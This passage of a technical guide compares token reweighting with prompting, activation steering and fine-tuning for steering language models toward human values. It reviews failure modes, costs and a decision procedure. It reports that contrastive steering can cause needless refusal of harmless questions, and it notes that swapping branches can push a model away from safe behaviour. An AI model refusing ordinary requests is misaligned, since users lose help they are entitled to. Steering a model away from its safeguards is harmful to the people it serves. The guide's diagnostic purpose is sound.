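None of these conversations tested token reweighting. Liscio and colleagues note that the evidence for methods that need no retraining, including those that change logits, comes largely from single answers. Reweighting acts on every token, as a steering vector does, so its effect may fade less than that of an instruction given at the start. But the two branches of a prompt contrast may converge as the conversation grows, as they can within a single answer, which would weaken the effect. An operator can check for this by recording the KL divergence between the branches at each turn,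 alongside the value and quality scores.

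## How reweighting goes wrong and how to notice it

### Collapse into repeated fragments

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* tried contrastive decoding before settling on activation steering. This method raised the probability of tokens that were more likely under a value-conditioned model than under a neutral one. One of the four configurations weighted all the values equally, and the other three separately targeted accuracy, technology and economics, and social justice. All four produced fragments such as "TheTheassistantTheTheTheThe" and scored zero on every value.

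The researchers argue that the method fails to distinguish tokens typical of a value from tokens that continue a sentence well, so the text becomes incoherent whenever the reweighting is strong enough to be useful. On this account, contrast can reduce toxicity because the words it promotes are usually sensible continuations, but for subtler values the two sets of tokens overlap too little. The published fragment doesn't fit this explanation well. Neither "The" nor "assistant" is typical of social justice, and a method that promoted value words at the expense of grammar should have produced something more like "equity equity communities".

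Another possible explanation is that the formula flattened the neutral tokens, as subtraction does without a mask. The paper doesn't give the formula, strengths, mask or model for this test, so readers can't check. Flattening can do this much damage. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the logits of an uncensored version of Qwen2.5 7B, prompted to behave unsafely, from those of the original model. Their formula has no mask, and at full strength it makes all neutral tokens equally likely. Harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of answers that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost 0. Gibberish is rarely harmful, so the drop in quality may account for some of the safety gain.

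However, flattening doesn't explain the climate result neatly either. Sampling from a flattened distribution should give a jumble of unrelated tokens, but the researchers used greedy decoding in their main experiments. Below full strength, flattening keeps neutral tokens in the same order, so the greedy choice among them doesn't change. At full strength or above it could change, but flattening gives no reason to favour a word as common as "The". The repetition of one common word looks more like the result of a bug in which the program failed to feed the chosen tokens back to the model, and so chose the first word of the answer again at every step. "Assistant" is also a role label in chat formatting, which could point to a formatting error, but one short fragment isn't enough to establish the cause.

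A strong contrast can leave a model coherent when the formula keeps the base logits and a mask limits sampling to the model's likely tokens. In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B with two prompts, one asking for brevity and the other for thorough checking. They multiplied the difference in logits by five, added it to the logits of Qwen3-32B, and sampled only from the large model's own top-p tokens. Accuracy on 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming fell by only 0.9 points. This test concerned brevity, however, which is not a human value.

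To find the cause of a collapse, the operator can run the steering program with the same prompt in both branches, which makes the contrast zero at every token. With the same random seed and no mask, guidance should then reproduce the prompted model's text exactly. If it doesn't, the program has a bug. With subtraction, the same test shows the effect of flattening alone. If the text breaks only when the prompts differ, the operator should lower the strength or tighten the mask.

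Contrast may have worked better for safety because the main decision comes early, and either option, "Sure" or "Sorry", can begin a sensible answer. Promoting one therefore doesn't damage the sentence. Bi and colleagues tested honesty with multiple-choice questions, which can't show whether longer text would become incoherent. They also used a mask, and without it PromptCD's answers to factual questions often became incoherent too.

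### Improvements that come from the mask

A mask can also make steering look better than it is. It removes unlikely tokens, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examined contrastive methods meant to stop models from describing objects that aren't in an image. Under sampling, the mask alone significantly improved performance, although its designers did not intend it to reduce such errors.

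Comparing masked, steered answers with unmasked, unsteered ones could hide a loss of quality, because the mask might raise coherence by as much as the contrast lowers it. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) includes the right control, sampling with the mask but without the contrast.

### Value words without different advice

An answer can sound more traditional and still give the same advice: "Your parents' customs deserve respect, and honouring them matters, but you should follow your own plans." Steering toward tradition can promote words like "customs" and "honouring" at many points in the answer, but only a few tokens determine the recommendation. If the model gives the opposite recommendation a low probability at those tokens, the mask removes it, and steering can change only the surrounding words.

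A judge who rates how strongly an answer emphasizes a value may not notice whether the facts or advice in it have changed. Two examples from the climate study, both using activation steering, show the difference. When asked how pollution in Los Angeles compares with the 1970s, the model gave a technical comparison under ordinary steering toward social justice. With steering corrected for overlap between values, it kept the figures and added a discussion of vulnerable communities. Its social justice rating rose from 0 to 4 out of 5, although the factual answer was the same. In the other example, a tenant asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation. Ordinary steering toward accuracy produced arguments about cost and property value, while corrected steering produced advice to inspect the attic, take photographs and measure the insulation. The rating rose from 3 to 5, and this time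 the advice changed too.

To check whether steering changed the advice or only the wording, an operator can ask a judge to classify what each answer recommends, without revealing which answers are steered. For the family business question, the options might be stay, leave, wait and no recommendation. If the judge finds more emphasis on tradition in 70 of 100 steered answers, but only 6 recommend something different from their unsteered counterparts, steering has mostly changed the vocabulary.

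The first remedy is to rewrite the prompts so that they differ in what they tell the model to recommend. "Recommend what the family's customs require" works better than "value tradition". If that fails, scoring whole answers can favour openings that lead to a different recommendation, which reweighting single tokens can't do.

### Scores that reward the wrong tokens

A learned score can favour tokens for reasons unrelated to the target. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

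The models scored words differently, even when they came from the same developer. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and another to "freedom" and "opportunity". Steering with the second model could therefore push answers toward something like self-direction when the operator wanted only generally good answers.

The scores also had several biases:

- **Common words scored higher.** After Christian and colleagues adjusted for whether words were positive or negative, this held in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question and eight for a "worst thing" version. A base model already favours common words, so steering with such a score favours them twice.
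- **Terms for some groups scored very low.** "Black people" ranked about 203rd among roughly 7,500 items on a website where visitors compare things in pairs, but about 6,591st on average among the reward models. Christian and colleagues suggest that training data for harmlessness often mentions such groups in rejected answers. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to that alone.
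- **"Worst" was not the reverse of "best".** Noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions. Reversing the sign of a score may therefore fail to steer toward the opposite value.
- **High-scoring text could be malformed.** An automated search for longer answers often found ungrammatical strings. One model gave "LOVE" about 4.6 points, but gave it 9.0 with a pair of asterisks on each side. At $\beta = 1$, that difference would multiply the odds by almost 90.

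Reward models learn from full answers, so one-word answers are unusual inputs for them, and these rankings may not carry over to words within a sentence. But a method such as ARGS also gives reward models unusual inputs, because it uses them to score unfinished text.

An operator can test for these biases by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in the name of a group, the formatting or the use of a rare synonym for a common word. A large difference in score means steering will favour one version for the wrong reason. It also helps to check the steered answers with a second reward model, preferably one built on a different base model, because Christian and colleagues found signs that reward models inherit biases from their base.

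### Stereotypes in the prompt or the expert

Steering can make a value easier to recognise by turning the speaker into a caricature. Suppose that, in an answer about a family business, the next word has a 5% chance of being "church" in the base distribution and a 30% chance under a prompt for tradition. Tilting at $g = 2$ raises this to 78%. If people who value tradition would rarely mention church in this context, the steered answer is worse than the prompted one, even though a judge may find it more traditional.

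A prompt can also change values that its author didn't mean to change. In the climate study, the researchers gave a model personas for different values and rated how much its answers to 20 questions emphasized each value, on a scale from 0 to 10. A social justice persona raised emphasis on social justice by 2.80 points and on future ethics by 0.90, but lowered emphasis on accuracy by 0.75. A technology and economics persona lowered emphasis on accuracy by 1 point. A contrast between either persona and a neutral prompt would amplify these side effects along with the intended value.

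The researchers also think that one method steered well toward social justice because its persona produced the most distinctive text. A large steering effect may therefore mean that the persona is a caricature, since a caricature's text is more distinctive than an ordinary person's.

It is best to look for stereotypes before steering. An operator can sample 50 answers using the value prompt alone and list their examples, reasons and recommendations. If nearly all the answers mention the same few things, steering will make the repetition worse. Comparing the answers with writing by people who hold the value shows what is missing.

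Averaging the log-probabilities from several prompts can reduce stereotyping. One prompt might describe a farmer who wants to keep the land in the family, and another a young programmer who cooks her grandmother's recipes. The average favours tokens that are plausible for both people and weakens details specific to one of them. A trained expert needs similar variety in its training text. Keeping $g$ at or below 1 also prevents steering from exaggerating any remaining stereotypes.

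### Excess refusal and lost accuracy

Subtracting a negative branch that complies with everything can cause excess refusal, because it promotes refusal even on harmless questions. Suppose someone asks how to kill a computer process. The safe prompt gives "Sorry" a probability of 5% and "Sure" 95%, while the harmful prompt gives them 1% and 99%. Guidance with $s = 1$ raises the chance of "Sorry" from 5% to 22%, and $s = 2$ raises it to 59%.

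A test set of harmless questions that sound dangerous will reveal excessive refusals. The operator should compare the steered model with the safe prompt alone, since the prompt itself may cause some refusals. Using the unprompted model as the negative branch may help, because it doesn't comply with everything. Swapping the two branches reverses the steering, so the same arithmetic can also push a model away from safe behaviour.

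If the value prompt alone causes factual errors, the prompt needs changing. If the errors appear only with the contrast, steering is probably changing tokens unrelated to the value.

Steering only when something has gone wrong can limit both problems. Hu, Huang and colleagues' main system withholds the latest 40 tokens of its answer from the user while a guard model checks the answer. If the guard finds unsafe content, the system deletes those tokens and rewrites them with contrastive decoding, up to five times. Steering every token at full strength had reduced the quality score, which is the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-4o's answers, to 0.01. At the same strength, this system scored 49.63, with a harmful rate of 4.57%.

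Self-criticism was a better way to rewrite the unsafe passages than contrast. When the model wrote a short criticism of its own answer and continued from there, quality was 55.95 and the harmful rate was 4.53%. Like the value filter, a guard is suitable only for a standard that the model already usually meets.

### A value with little to amplify

When the two branches barely differ, raising the strength can have almost no effect on the target until the text starts to deteriorate. If the value prompt makes a relevant token only 1.05 times as likely, doubling its odds against a neutral token requires a strength $g$ of about 14. At that strength, a token that the prompt's wording happens to make 1.3 times as likely has its odds multiplied by about 40, so steering mostly amplifies accidental effects of the wording.

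Activation steering showed a similar limit in the climate study. On Qwen2.5 7B, steering toward future ethics raised the other values 5.6 to 12.2 points more than the target with all four methods. The researchers conclude that the steering vector contained too little information specific to that value. On Llama 3.2 3B, the effect of steering toward technology and economics also depended on the question, with a net effect of 27.7 points when the question involved the target and 5.4 when it didn't.

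Another possible reason for the weak result on future ethics is that almost half the questions already involved that value, so the unsteered answers may have emphasised it too heavily to leave much room for more. An operator can tell these causes apart by scoring the answers to each prompt before steering. If both prompts produce answers with little of the value, the operator needs a better description, some examples or a trained expert. If both produce answers with a lot of it, steering is unnecessary.

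### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out their thinking before the final answer, so an operator must decide which part to steer. Safety studies suggest that whether a model will refuse is often determined very early in its reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested four open models with a linear probe on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The probe predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Once a short opening was fixed, later reasoning tended to continue in the same direction. Passages that looked like careful thought about safety had little influence on the answer.

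Steering that starts late in the reasoning may add value words without changing the decision. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes a method that inserts a short phrase during the first few reasoning steps when a monitor flags a step as unsafe. Phrases such as "think safely" redirected harmful reasoning much more often than a general "Wait, think again". The method doesn't reweight tokens, but its results support steering early.

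Luo and Chen tested reweighting directly, steering only the reasoning and letting the large model write the final answer by itself. The reasoning became 31% shorter overall. Between 65% and 89% of the removed tokens came after the correct answer had first appeared, where the model would otherwise have kept checking it. Accuracy held up well in most tests, but on graduate-level science questions the reasoning shrank the most, by 46%, and accuracy fell the most, by 2.4 points.

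On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, blocking a fixed list of 17 words such as "wait" and "but" lowered accuracy by 14.4 points, while the contrast left it unchanged. The contrast made "but" less likely after the model had reached an answer and hardly affected it before then. A table of value words, as in SWAI, can't adjust to context in this way.

Intervening just before the final answer can lower accuracy. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports the effects of inserting text at that point to encourage more checking. Doing this on every problem lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points. One version that intervened only where a predictor flagged a likely mistake corrected 26 of 90 wrong solutions but made 14 correct ones wrong.

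None of these experiments targeted a human value, but the evidence favours steering the reasoning from its first token and leaving the final answer unsteered when the value should change the recommendation. If the reasoning has already concluded that someone should leave the family business, "stay" will be very unlikely in the final answer, and a mask will probably exclude it. Steering only the final answer makes more sense when the aim is to change tone or emphasis. An operator should still compare steering the reasoning, the answer and both, using some questions about the value and some problems with known solutions.

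### Finding the cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken text even with the same prompt in both branches | Flattened neutral tokens, or an error in the program | Switch from subtraction to guidance; if the text is still broken, check the chat formatting and that both branches receive each new token |
| Broken text only when the prompts differ | Too much strength, or a loose mask | Lower the strength, then tighten the mask |
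| Equal improvement with the mask alone | Less random sampling | Use masked, unsteered text as the baseline |
| More value words but the same recommendation | Steering changes wording after the decision is set | Rewrite the prompts to ask for different recommendations |
| High scores for odd formatting, or avoidance of certain groups | Bias in the reward model | Score matched pairs of answers and check with a second reward model |
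| The same few details in every answer | A stereotyped prompt or expert | Average several varied prompts and keep $g$ at or below 1 |
| Refusal of harmless questions | A negative branch that complies with everything | Use the unprompted model as the negative branch |
| More factual errors than with the value prompt alone | Steering where the value is irrelevant | Steer fewer tokens, or only answers that a guard flags |
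| Little change at any strength | Branches that barely differ, or a value already near its maximum | Score the answers to each prompt without steering |
| Other values rise with the target | Spillover | Compare the value prompt with an average of many value prompts |
| The effect fades during a conversation | Branches that converge as the text grows | Record the divergence between them at every turn |
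| Reasoning mentions the value but the answer ignores it | Steering starts too late | Steer from the first reasoning token |

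## Reweighting compared with an instruction in the prompt

The simplest alternative to reweighting with two contrasting prompts is to use the positive prompt alone as an ordinary instruction. In the PromptCD tests, instructions alone accounted for about 20 of the 23 points by which steering raised the match rate. Reweighting is therefore worth using only if it adds enough to a good instruction. The closest evidence comes from work on steering activations toward human values and work on reweighting tokens to make models obey rules.

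### An instruction against a steering vector

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* compares an instruction with activation steering on 200 climate questions, using Llama 3.2 3B. The steering changed the model's internal states, not its token probabilities, so the results apply only indirectly to reweighting. The instruction was one sentence in the system prompt, such as "Please emphasize social equity and fairness in your response." The table gives net steering effects in percentage points.

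| Target | Corrected steering | Instruction | p-value of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 14.4 | 14.9 | 0.92 |
| Technology and economics | 14.3 | 25.6 | 0.014 |
| Social justice | 22.5 | 15.6 | 0.16 |
| Future ethics | 4.6 | 11.5 | 0.15 |
| Average | 14.0 | 16.9 | 0.23 |

The paper's main results give slightly different steering figures for the individual values but the same average. The instruction did at least as well on average, though a p-value of 0.23 doesn't show that the two methods are equally effective. One p-value of 0.014 among four targets is only borderline evidence for the instruction. The settings also differed, as the model sampled its prompted answers at a temperature of 0.7 with a limit of 200 tokens, but generated its steered answers greedily with a limit of 256.

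The comparison also used the weakest of three phrasings of the instruction. On 50 of the questions, the plain request had a net effect of 12.6 points. Adding a description of the value raised this to 21.5, and a persona, such as an environmental justice advocate, raised it to 29.2. Corrected steering scored 15.3 on the same questions. For social justice alone, the instruction's effect ranged from 8.0 to 42.7 points depending on the wording.

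The researchers treat this spread as a weakness of prompting, since the strength of an instruction depends on its phrasing. But the spread also means that rewriting one sentence produced a larger gain than steering did. The persona's lead calls for some caution, because the judge gave higher scores for emphasis and a caricature emphasises its value very strongly. Steering raised the other values least, with a spillover of 42.5%, compared with 44.3% to 48.9% for the instructions.

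The researchers then added the plain instruction to corrected steering, on 100 questions. Lower perplexity and higher fluency are better.

| Method | Net effect | Median perplexity | Fluency (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction alone | 17.1 | 2.32 | 4.03 |
| Steering alone | 12.9 | 2.48 | 3.97 |
| Both, steering at half strength | 27.7 | 2.49 | 3.99 |
| Both, steering at full strength | 37.3 | 2.79 | 4.01 |

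At half strength, the combination had twice the effect of steering alone, with no measurable loss of quality. At full strength, its effect exceeded the sum of the two separate effects, so steering did more than duplicate the instruction's effect. However, 27.7 points is about what the persona alone achieved on the smaller set of questions. The researchers didn't test steering together with the persona, so it's unclear how much steering would add to an instruction that already works well.

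### Guidance added to a system prompt

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether token reweighting makes a model better at obeying the rules in a system prompt, such as staying on a topic or avoiding certain words. They applied classifier-free guidance with a plausibility mask to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In most tests, the negative branch received the user's message without the system prompt.

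They also fine-tuned a second version of the model on realistic system prompts and preference pairs. The table shows pass rates for both versions with the prompt alone and with guidance at $s = 1$, the strength equivalent to PromptCD's usual setting.

| Test | Original model: prompt / guidance | Fine-tuned model: prompt / guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written requests that fit or break the rules | 51.9% / 55.6% | 66.5% / 66.1% |
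| Conversations filled with unrelated tasks | 63.3% / 76.8% | 81.3% / 83.9% |
| Rules for games and security tasks | 62.3% / 60.7% or 63.3% | 85.3% / 84.4% or 86.1% |
| Attacks on a secret access code | 55.4% / 61.0% | 77.8% / 79.2% |
| Precise formatting instructions | 66.6% / 75.1% | 84.0% / 83.4% |

The third test has two guidance results because Mu and colleagues tried two negative branches, one that removed the whole system prompt and one that removed only the rules. On the original model, guidance clearly helped with distracting conversations and formatting instructions, but the margins of error overlap for the other gains. On the fine-tuned model, guidance made no clear difference on any test. Fine-tuning alone beat guidance on all five tests, and it doesn't require running a second branch. OPAD's advantage over plain prompting also shrank on models that followed instructions better.

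On the formatting test, moving the instructions from the system prompt to the start of the user's message worked as well as guidance and took much less compute. Mu and colleagues found that the move raised the original model's pass rate from 66.6% to 77.9%, while the best of the ten guidance strengths they tried reached 77.2%. An operator should therefore try an instruction in both places before running a second branch.

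A value instruction that works by itself may also fail in a system prompt with many other instructions. Mu and colleagues put between 1 and 20 if-then rules into the system prompt of an adventure game and checked whether models followed them. The pass rates of GPT-4o, o3-mini and three other models from 2024 and early 2025 approached zero as the number of rules grew. The real system prompts they collected had about five rules on average. They didn't try guidance on this test, and current models may cope better.

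### Prompts, vectors and fine-tuning for personal values

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* compares prompts with two stronger interventions on Schwartz's values. The study surveyed 959 Americans with a 57-item questionnaire and chose 152 people with very different priorities. Llama 3.1 8B then advised each person on dilemmas in which values conflict.

For each dilemma, a language model labelled which of the 19 values were relevant. The program multiplied each label by the importance the person gave that value and kept the two values with the highest scores. The targeted prompt defined these two values and named up to two relevant values that mattered little to the person. Activation steering added the vectors for the same two values. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each value and combined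 the adapters for the two chosen values.

One model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. The table shows the correlation between the resulting ranking and the person's own, where 1 is perfect agreement. Another model rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer's reasoning supported its advice.

| Method | Correlation with the person's values | Quality of reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
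| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Activation steering and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuning and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The targeted prompt matched fine-tuning, beat activation steering, and produced better reasoning than either. It also did better than a prompt that listed all 19 values, so an operator whose prompt fails could try removing material before adding any. Demographic details barely helped.

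Adding vectors to the targeted prompt raised the correlation by 0.11 but lowered the reasoning score by 0.65. Adding fine-tuning instead raised the correlation by 0.15 and lowered the reasoning score by 0.40. Human raters marked the fine-tuned answers down less, scoring them 3.88 compared with 4.04 for the targeted prompt, so the model judge may have penalised answers for their values as well as for poor arguments.

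Readers may barely notice the gain from the prompt. On a scale from 1 to 6, people rated the two target values 4.62 in answers written with the targeted prompt and 4.44 in those without it. Values about personal success and power were the hardest to express under every method. The researchers suggest these values conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults.

### When the model no longer understands the instruction

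Training can make a value harder to elicit with any prompt. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one end, then asked the models to answer according to either end.

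The models soon chose the trained side by default, as intended. With further training, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to take the other side, even on topics the training had not covered. This happened with three common training methods. The loss came later in open-ended answers, where some models could still argue for the untrained side after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions.

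Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Dierking and colleagues gave the models the same questions and asked them which answer expressed the requested perspective. Where steering failed, the models usually failed this recognition test too. Brief extra training on recognition questions alone raised both recognition and steerability in Llama 3.1 from near zero to over 90%, while the trained default mostly remained. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks. The experiments were deliberately one-sided, whereas deployed models learn from a mixture of signals.

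Dierking and colleagues didn't test reweighting on these models. It could help where a value prompt shifts the probabilities but not enough to change the answer, as in the "French" and "English" example. But a model that can't identify which answer is traditional probably gives similar probabilities under opposite prompts, which leaves reweighting little difference to amplify. Recognition training would then be a better remedy, and it adds no computation when the model generates text.

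A model may also express a value differently when prompted to than it does by default. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) built two steering vectors for each of Schwartz's ten values. Each vector was the average difference in the model's internal state between answers that expressed the value and answers that didn't. The model wrote the answers for the intrinsic vector with an empty system prompt, and those for the prompted vector with a system prompt that told it to hold the value.

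The two vectors overlapped only partly. In Qwen2.5 7B, the prompted vector raised scores on a six-point values questionnaire by an average of 2.21 points across five languages, and the intrinsic vector raised them by 1.74. In free-form answers scored from 0 to 10, the gains were nearly equal, at 1.04 for the prompted vector and 0.98 for the intrinsic vector.

Han and colleagues then removed from each vector the part it shared with the other. The remainder of the prompted vector still raised questionnaire scores by 1.62 points, compared with 0.47 for the intrinsic remainder. It also made the text repetitive. Only 20% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 40% for the intrinsic remainder, and answers about achievement often repeated "achieve", "excellence" and "goal". Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted remainder mainly strengthens instruction following.

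Contrasting the model's probabilities with and without a value prompt would probably amplify the same habit, but an expert model trained on writing by people who hold the value might avoid it.

### Two student experiments on toxic language

Two small studies, both bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, changed token probabilities to steer a model toward a narrow target, individual users' tolerance for toxic language. Both estimated each user's sensitivities from past ratings of model answers and measured how close a new answer's toxicity scores came to those of an answer the user had accepted.

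*STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026) used the DExperts formula with prompts in place of trained models. It prompted Llama 3.1 8B for respectful language in one branch and hostile language in the other. At the highest strength, 2.2, the average distance from the accepted answer fell by 12.7%, while accuracy on general knowledge questions fell only from 70.6% to 70.2%. Subtracting the hostile branch without adding the respectful one reduced the distance by only 9.6% and lowered accuracy to 68.5%.

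At a strength of 0.25, both methods did worse than no steering, by 8.7% and 15.3%. Trache suggests that the signal was too weak to overcome the model's usual tendencies. A weak signal would explain a lack of improvement, but not a decline. The results varied a lot between random samples of questions, so noise may account for part of the decline and part of the gain at high strength.

*Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026) scored the 20 most likely tokens at every step with a toxicity classifier and penalised each one according to six kinds of toxicity, weighted by the user's sensitivities. A different classifier evaluated the finished answers. Three versions of the method cut the error by 21%, 19% and 15%.

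The version with the smallest overall gain penalised a token only when its toxicity exceeded what the user normally accepted. It could affect 13% of the prompts, compared with 78% for the always-on version, but it achieved about 70% of that version's gain. This fits the earlier evidence for selective steering. Coroi also found that the reductions followed each user's own sensitivities more closely than shuffled sensitivities.

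Neither experiment compared steering with an instruction to respect the user's sensitivities, so a prompt might have worked as well. Coroi set prompting aside because it offers no hard guarantee about the output, but penalizing individual tokens doesn't guarantee anything about the finished answer either.

### Control over strength and balance

Reweighting lets the operator adjust how strongly the model favors a value by changing a number. In an instruction, the operator can write "strongly value tradition" or "slightly value tradition", but there is no natural way to phrase a strength of 1.3 or weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A program can also change the number for each user or question and log exactly what it did.

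The strength number is less precise than it looks when the method contrasts two prompts, because rewording either prompt changes the ratio that the strength multiplies. The same strength can therefore have different effects with two versions of the same request. Vectors and trained experts avoid this sensitivity to wording once someone has built them.

Exact weights don't guarantee the intended balance either. In the climate study, the researchers asked for equal amounts of two values and compared ordinary steering with steering corrected for overlap between the values' vectors. For accuracy and technology, whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.62, the correction raised the net effect from −0.5 to 5.5 points. For social justice and future ethics, whose similarity was 0.87, it lowered the effect from 15.5 to 3.5 points, because separating such similar directions requires large, opposing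 adjustments. The researchers also don't claim that small changes in the weights noticeably change the answers.

The case for reweighting is stronger when the rest of the conversation competes with the instruction. Guidance helped most in Mu and colleagues' test with unrelated tasks, and a system prompt's effect often faded during the conversations in *Model vs. User*. Repeating the instruction is an easier remedy to try first, though reminders had mixed results in *Model vs. User*.

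### Computing cost

Steering toward $K$ values by reweighting, with a positive and a negative prompt for each, requires $2K$ branches. Each branch runs the model once per token and keeps its own cache of intermediate results, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time. An instruction requires one branch and a slightly longer prompt.

This example assumes five values, a 100-token prompt for each value, a 2,000-token conversation and a 300-token answer. It also assumes a model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, or about 131 kilobytes per token.

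| Arrangement | Model runs per token | Tokens in the caches | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt naming all five values | 1 | 2,800 | 0.37 GB |
| Five value prompts and one unprompted branch | 6 | 14,300 | 1.87 GB |
| Ten branches | 10 | 24,000 | 3.15 GB |
| Ten branches that share the conversation | 10 | 6,000 | 0.79 GB |

The last row depends on where the value prompts go. A model's cached results for a token depend only on that token and the text before it, so branches that begin with different prompts can't share a cache for the text that follows. If each value prompt comes after the conversation, all ten branches can share one cache of the conversation, and each stores only the results for its own prompt and the answer.

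Generation time rises more slowly than the number of runs because a processor can work on several branches at once. With two branches, PromptCD and OPAD took at most about twice as long per token as ordinary generation, but those timings don't show how long ten branches would take. On a busy server, the extra branches also use capacity that could serve other users, even if each user notices little delay.

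Operators can reduce the computation by using one unprompted branch as the negative for every value, so $K$ values take $K + 1$ branches instead of $2K$. Steering only some tokens also reduces it. The inactive branches must eventually process the tokens they skipped, but they can process several in a single run, which is faster than generating them one by one. Activation steering needs no extra branches because it only adds a vector to an existing run.

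### Access to the probabilities

Reweighting requires the operator to have access to the next-token probabilities, choose each token, and append it to every branch. Operators can do this with a model that runs on their own computers. In the value-profile study, the researchers used only prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model, because the other methods required access to the model's internals. The targeted prompt still raised the model's correlation with people's values from 0.06 to 0.35.

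Some control is possible if a service returns a short list of likely tokens with their probabilities. The positive branch's list is long enough if its least likely token falls below the plausibility mask's threshold, because every token that passes the mask must then be on the list. The negative branch is harder because the most useful tokens for steering are often those that the negative prompt makes unlikely. These tokens may be missing from its list, and a missing token could have any probability below the lowest one shown.

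The number of requests is a further obstacle. With one request per token and branch, a 300-token answer takes 600 requests for a single value. In the example above, each request would contain about 2,250 tokens on average, or 1.35 million in total, compared with about 2,100 for one ordinary request. Before building anything, an operator should check the provider's current documentation for four things:

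- how many candidate tokens the service returns with their probabilities;
- whether a request can continue a partly written answer;
- whether the service also exposes probabilities during hidden reasoning;
- how much it charges for text it has already processed.

### A decision procedure

1. Before testing, decide how many answers should express the value, how much quality you can give up and how large an improvement would justify the extra cost.
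2. Write several versions of the instruction. Include a plain request, a definition, a persona and a version that says what to recommend and which competing values matter less. Try each one in the system prompt and in the user's message.
3. Test the best version on new questions and in long conversations, including some where the user pushes the other way. Stop here if it meets the standard. If it works at first and then fades, try reminders.
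4. If it still falls short, show the model pairs of answers and ask which one expresses the value. Then compare the probabilities under the value prompt and its opposite at the tokens that determine the recommendation.

| Result of step 4 | What to do next |
| --- | --- |
| The model can't tell which answer expresses the value | Add examples, train it on recognition or use another model |
| The model can tell, but the two prompts give nearly the same probabilities | Rewrite the prompts or train an expert |
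| The prompts move the probabilities but not far enough to change the recommendation | Try reweighting |

5. Add guidance at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, with the best instruction in the positive branch. Use the same mask and sampling settings for the instruction alone.
6. Give the instruction the same computing budget. With two branches, for example, compare guidance with writing two answers and keeping the better one. Use a different judge for the final test from the one that picks the better answer.
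7. Test the chosen strength once on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

Reweighting is justified if it beats both the instruction alone and the instruction with the larger budget by the margin set in step 1, without exceeding the permitted loss of quality. The gain should appear in what the answers recommend, not only in how often they mention the value.

Suppose the final test has 200 questions, and the judge finds the steered answer's recommendations closer to the value on 76, those from the instruction alone closer on 44, and neither closer on the other 80. Steering leads by 16 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the counts were 62 and 50, the lead would be 6 points with nearly the same standard error. Chance could explain a lead that small, so the operator should keep the instruction.
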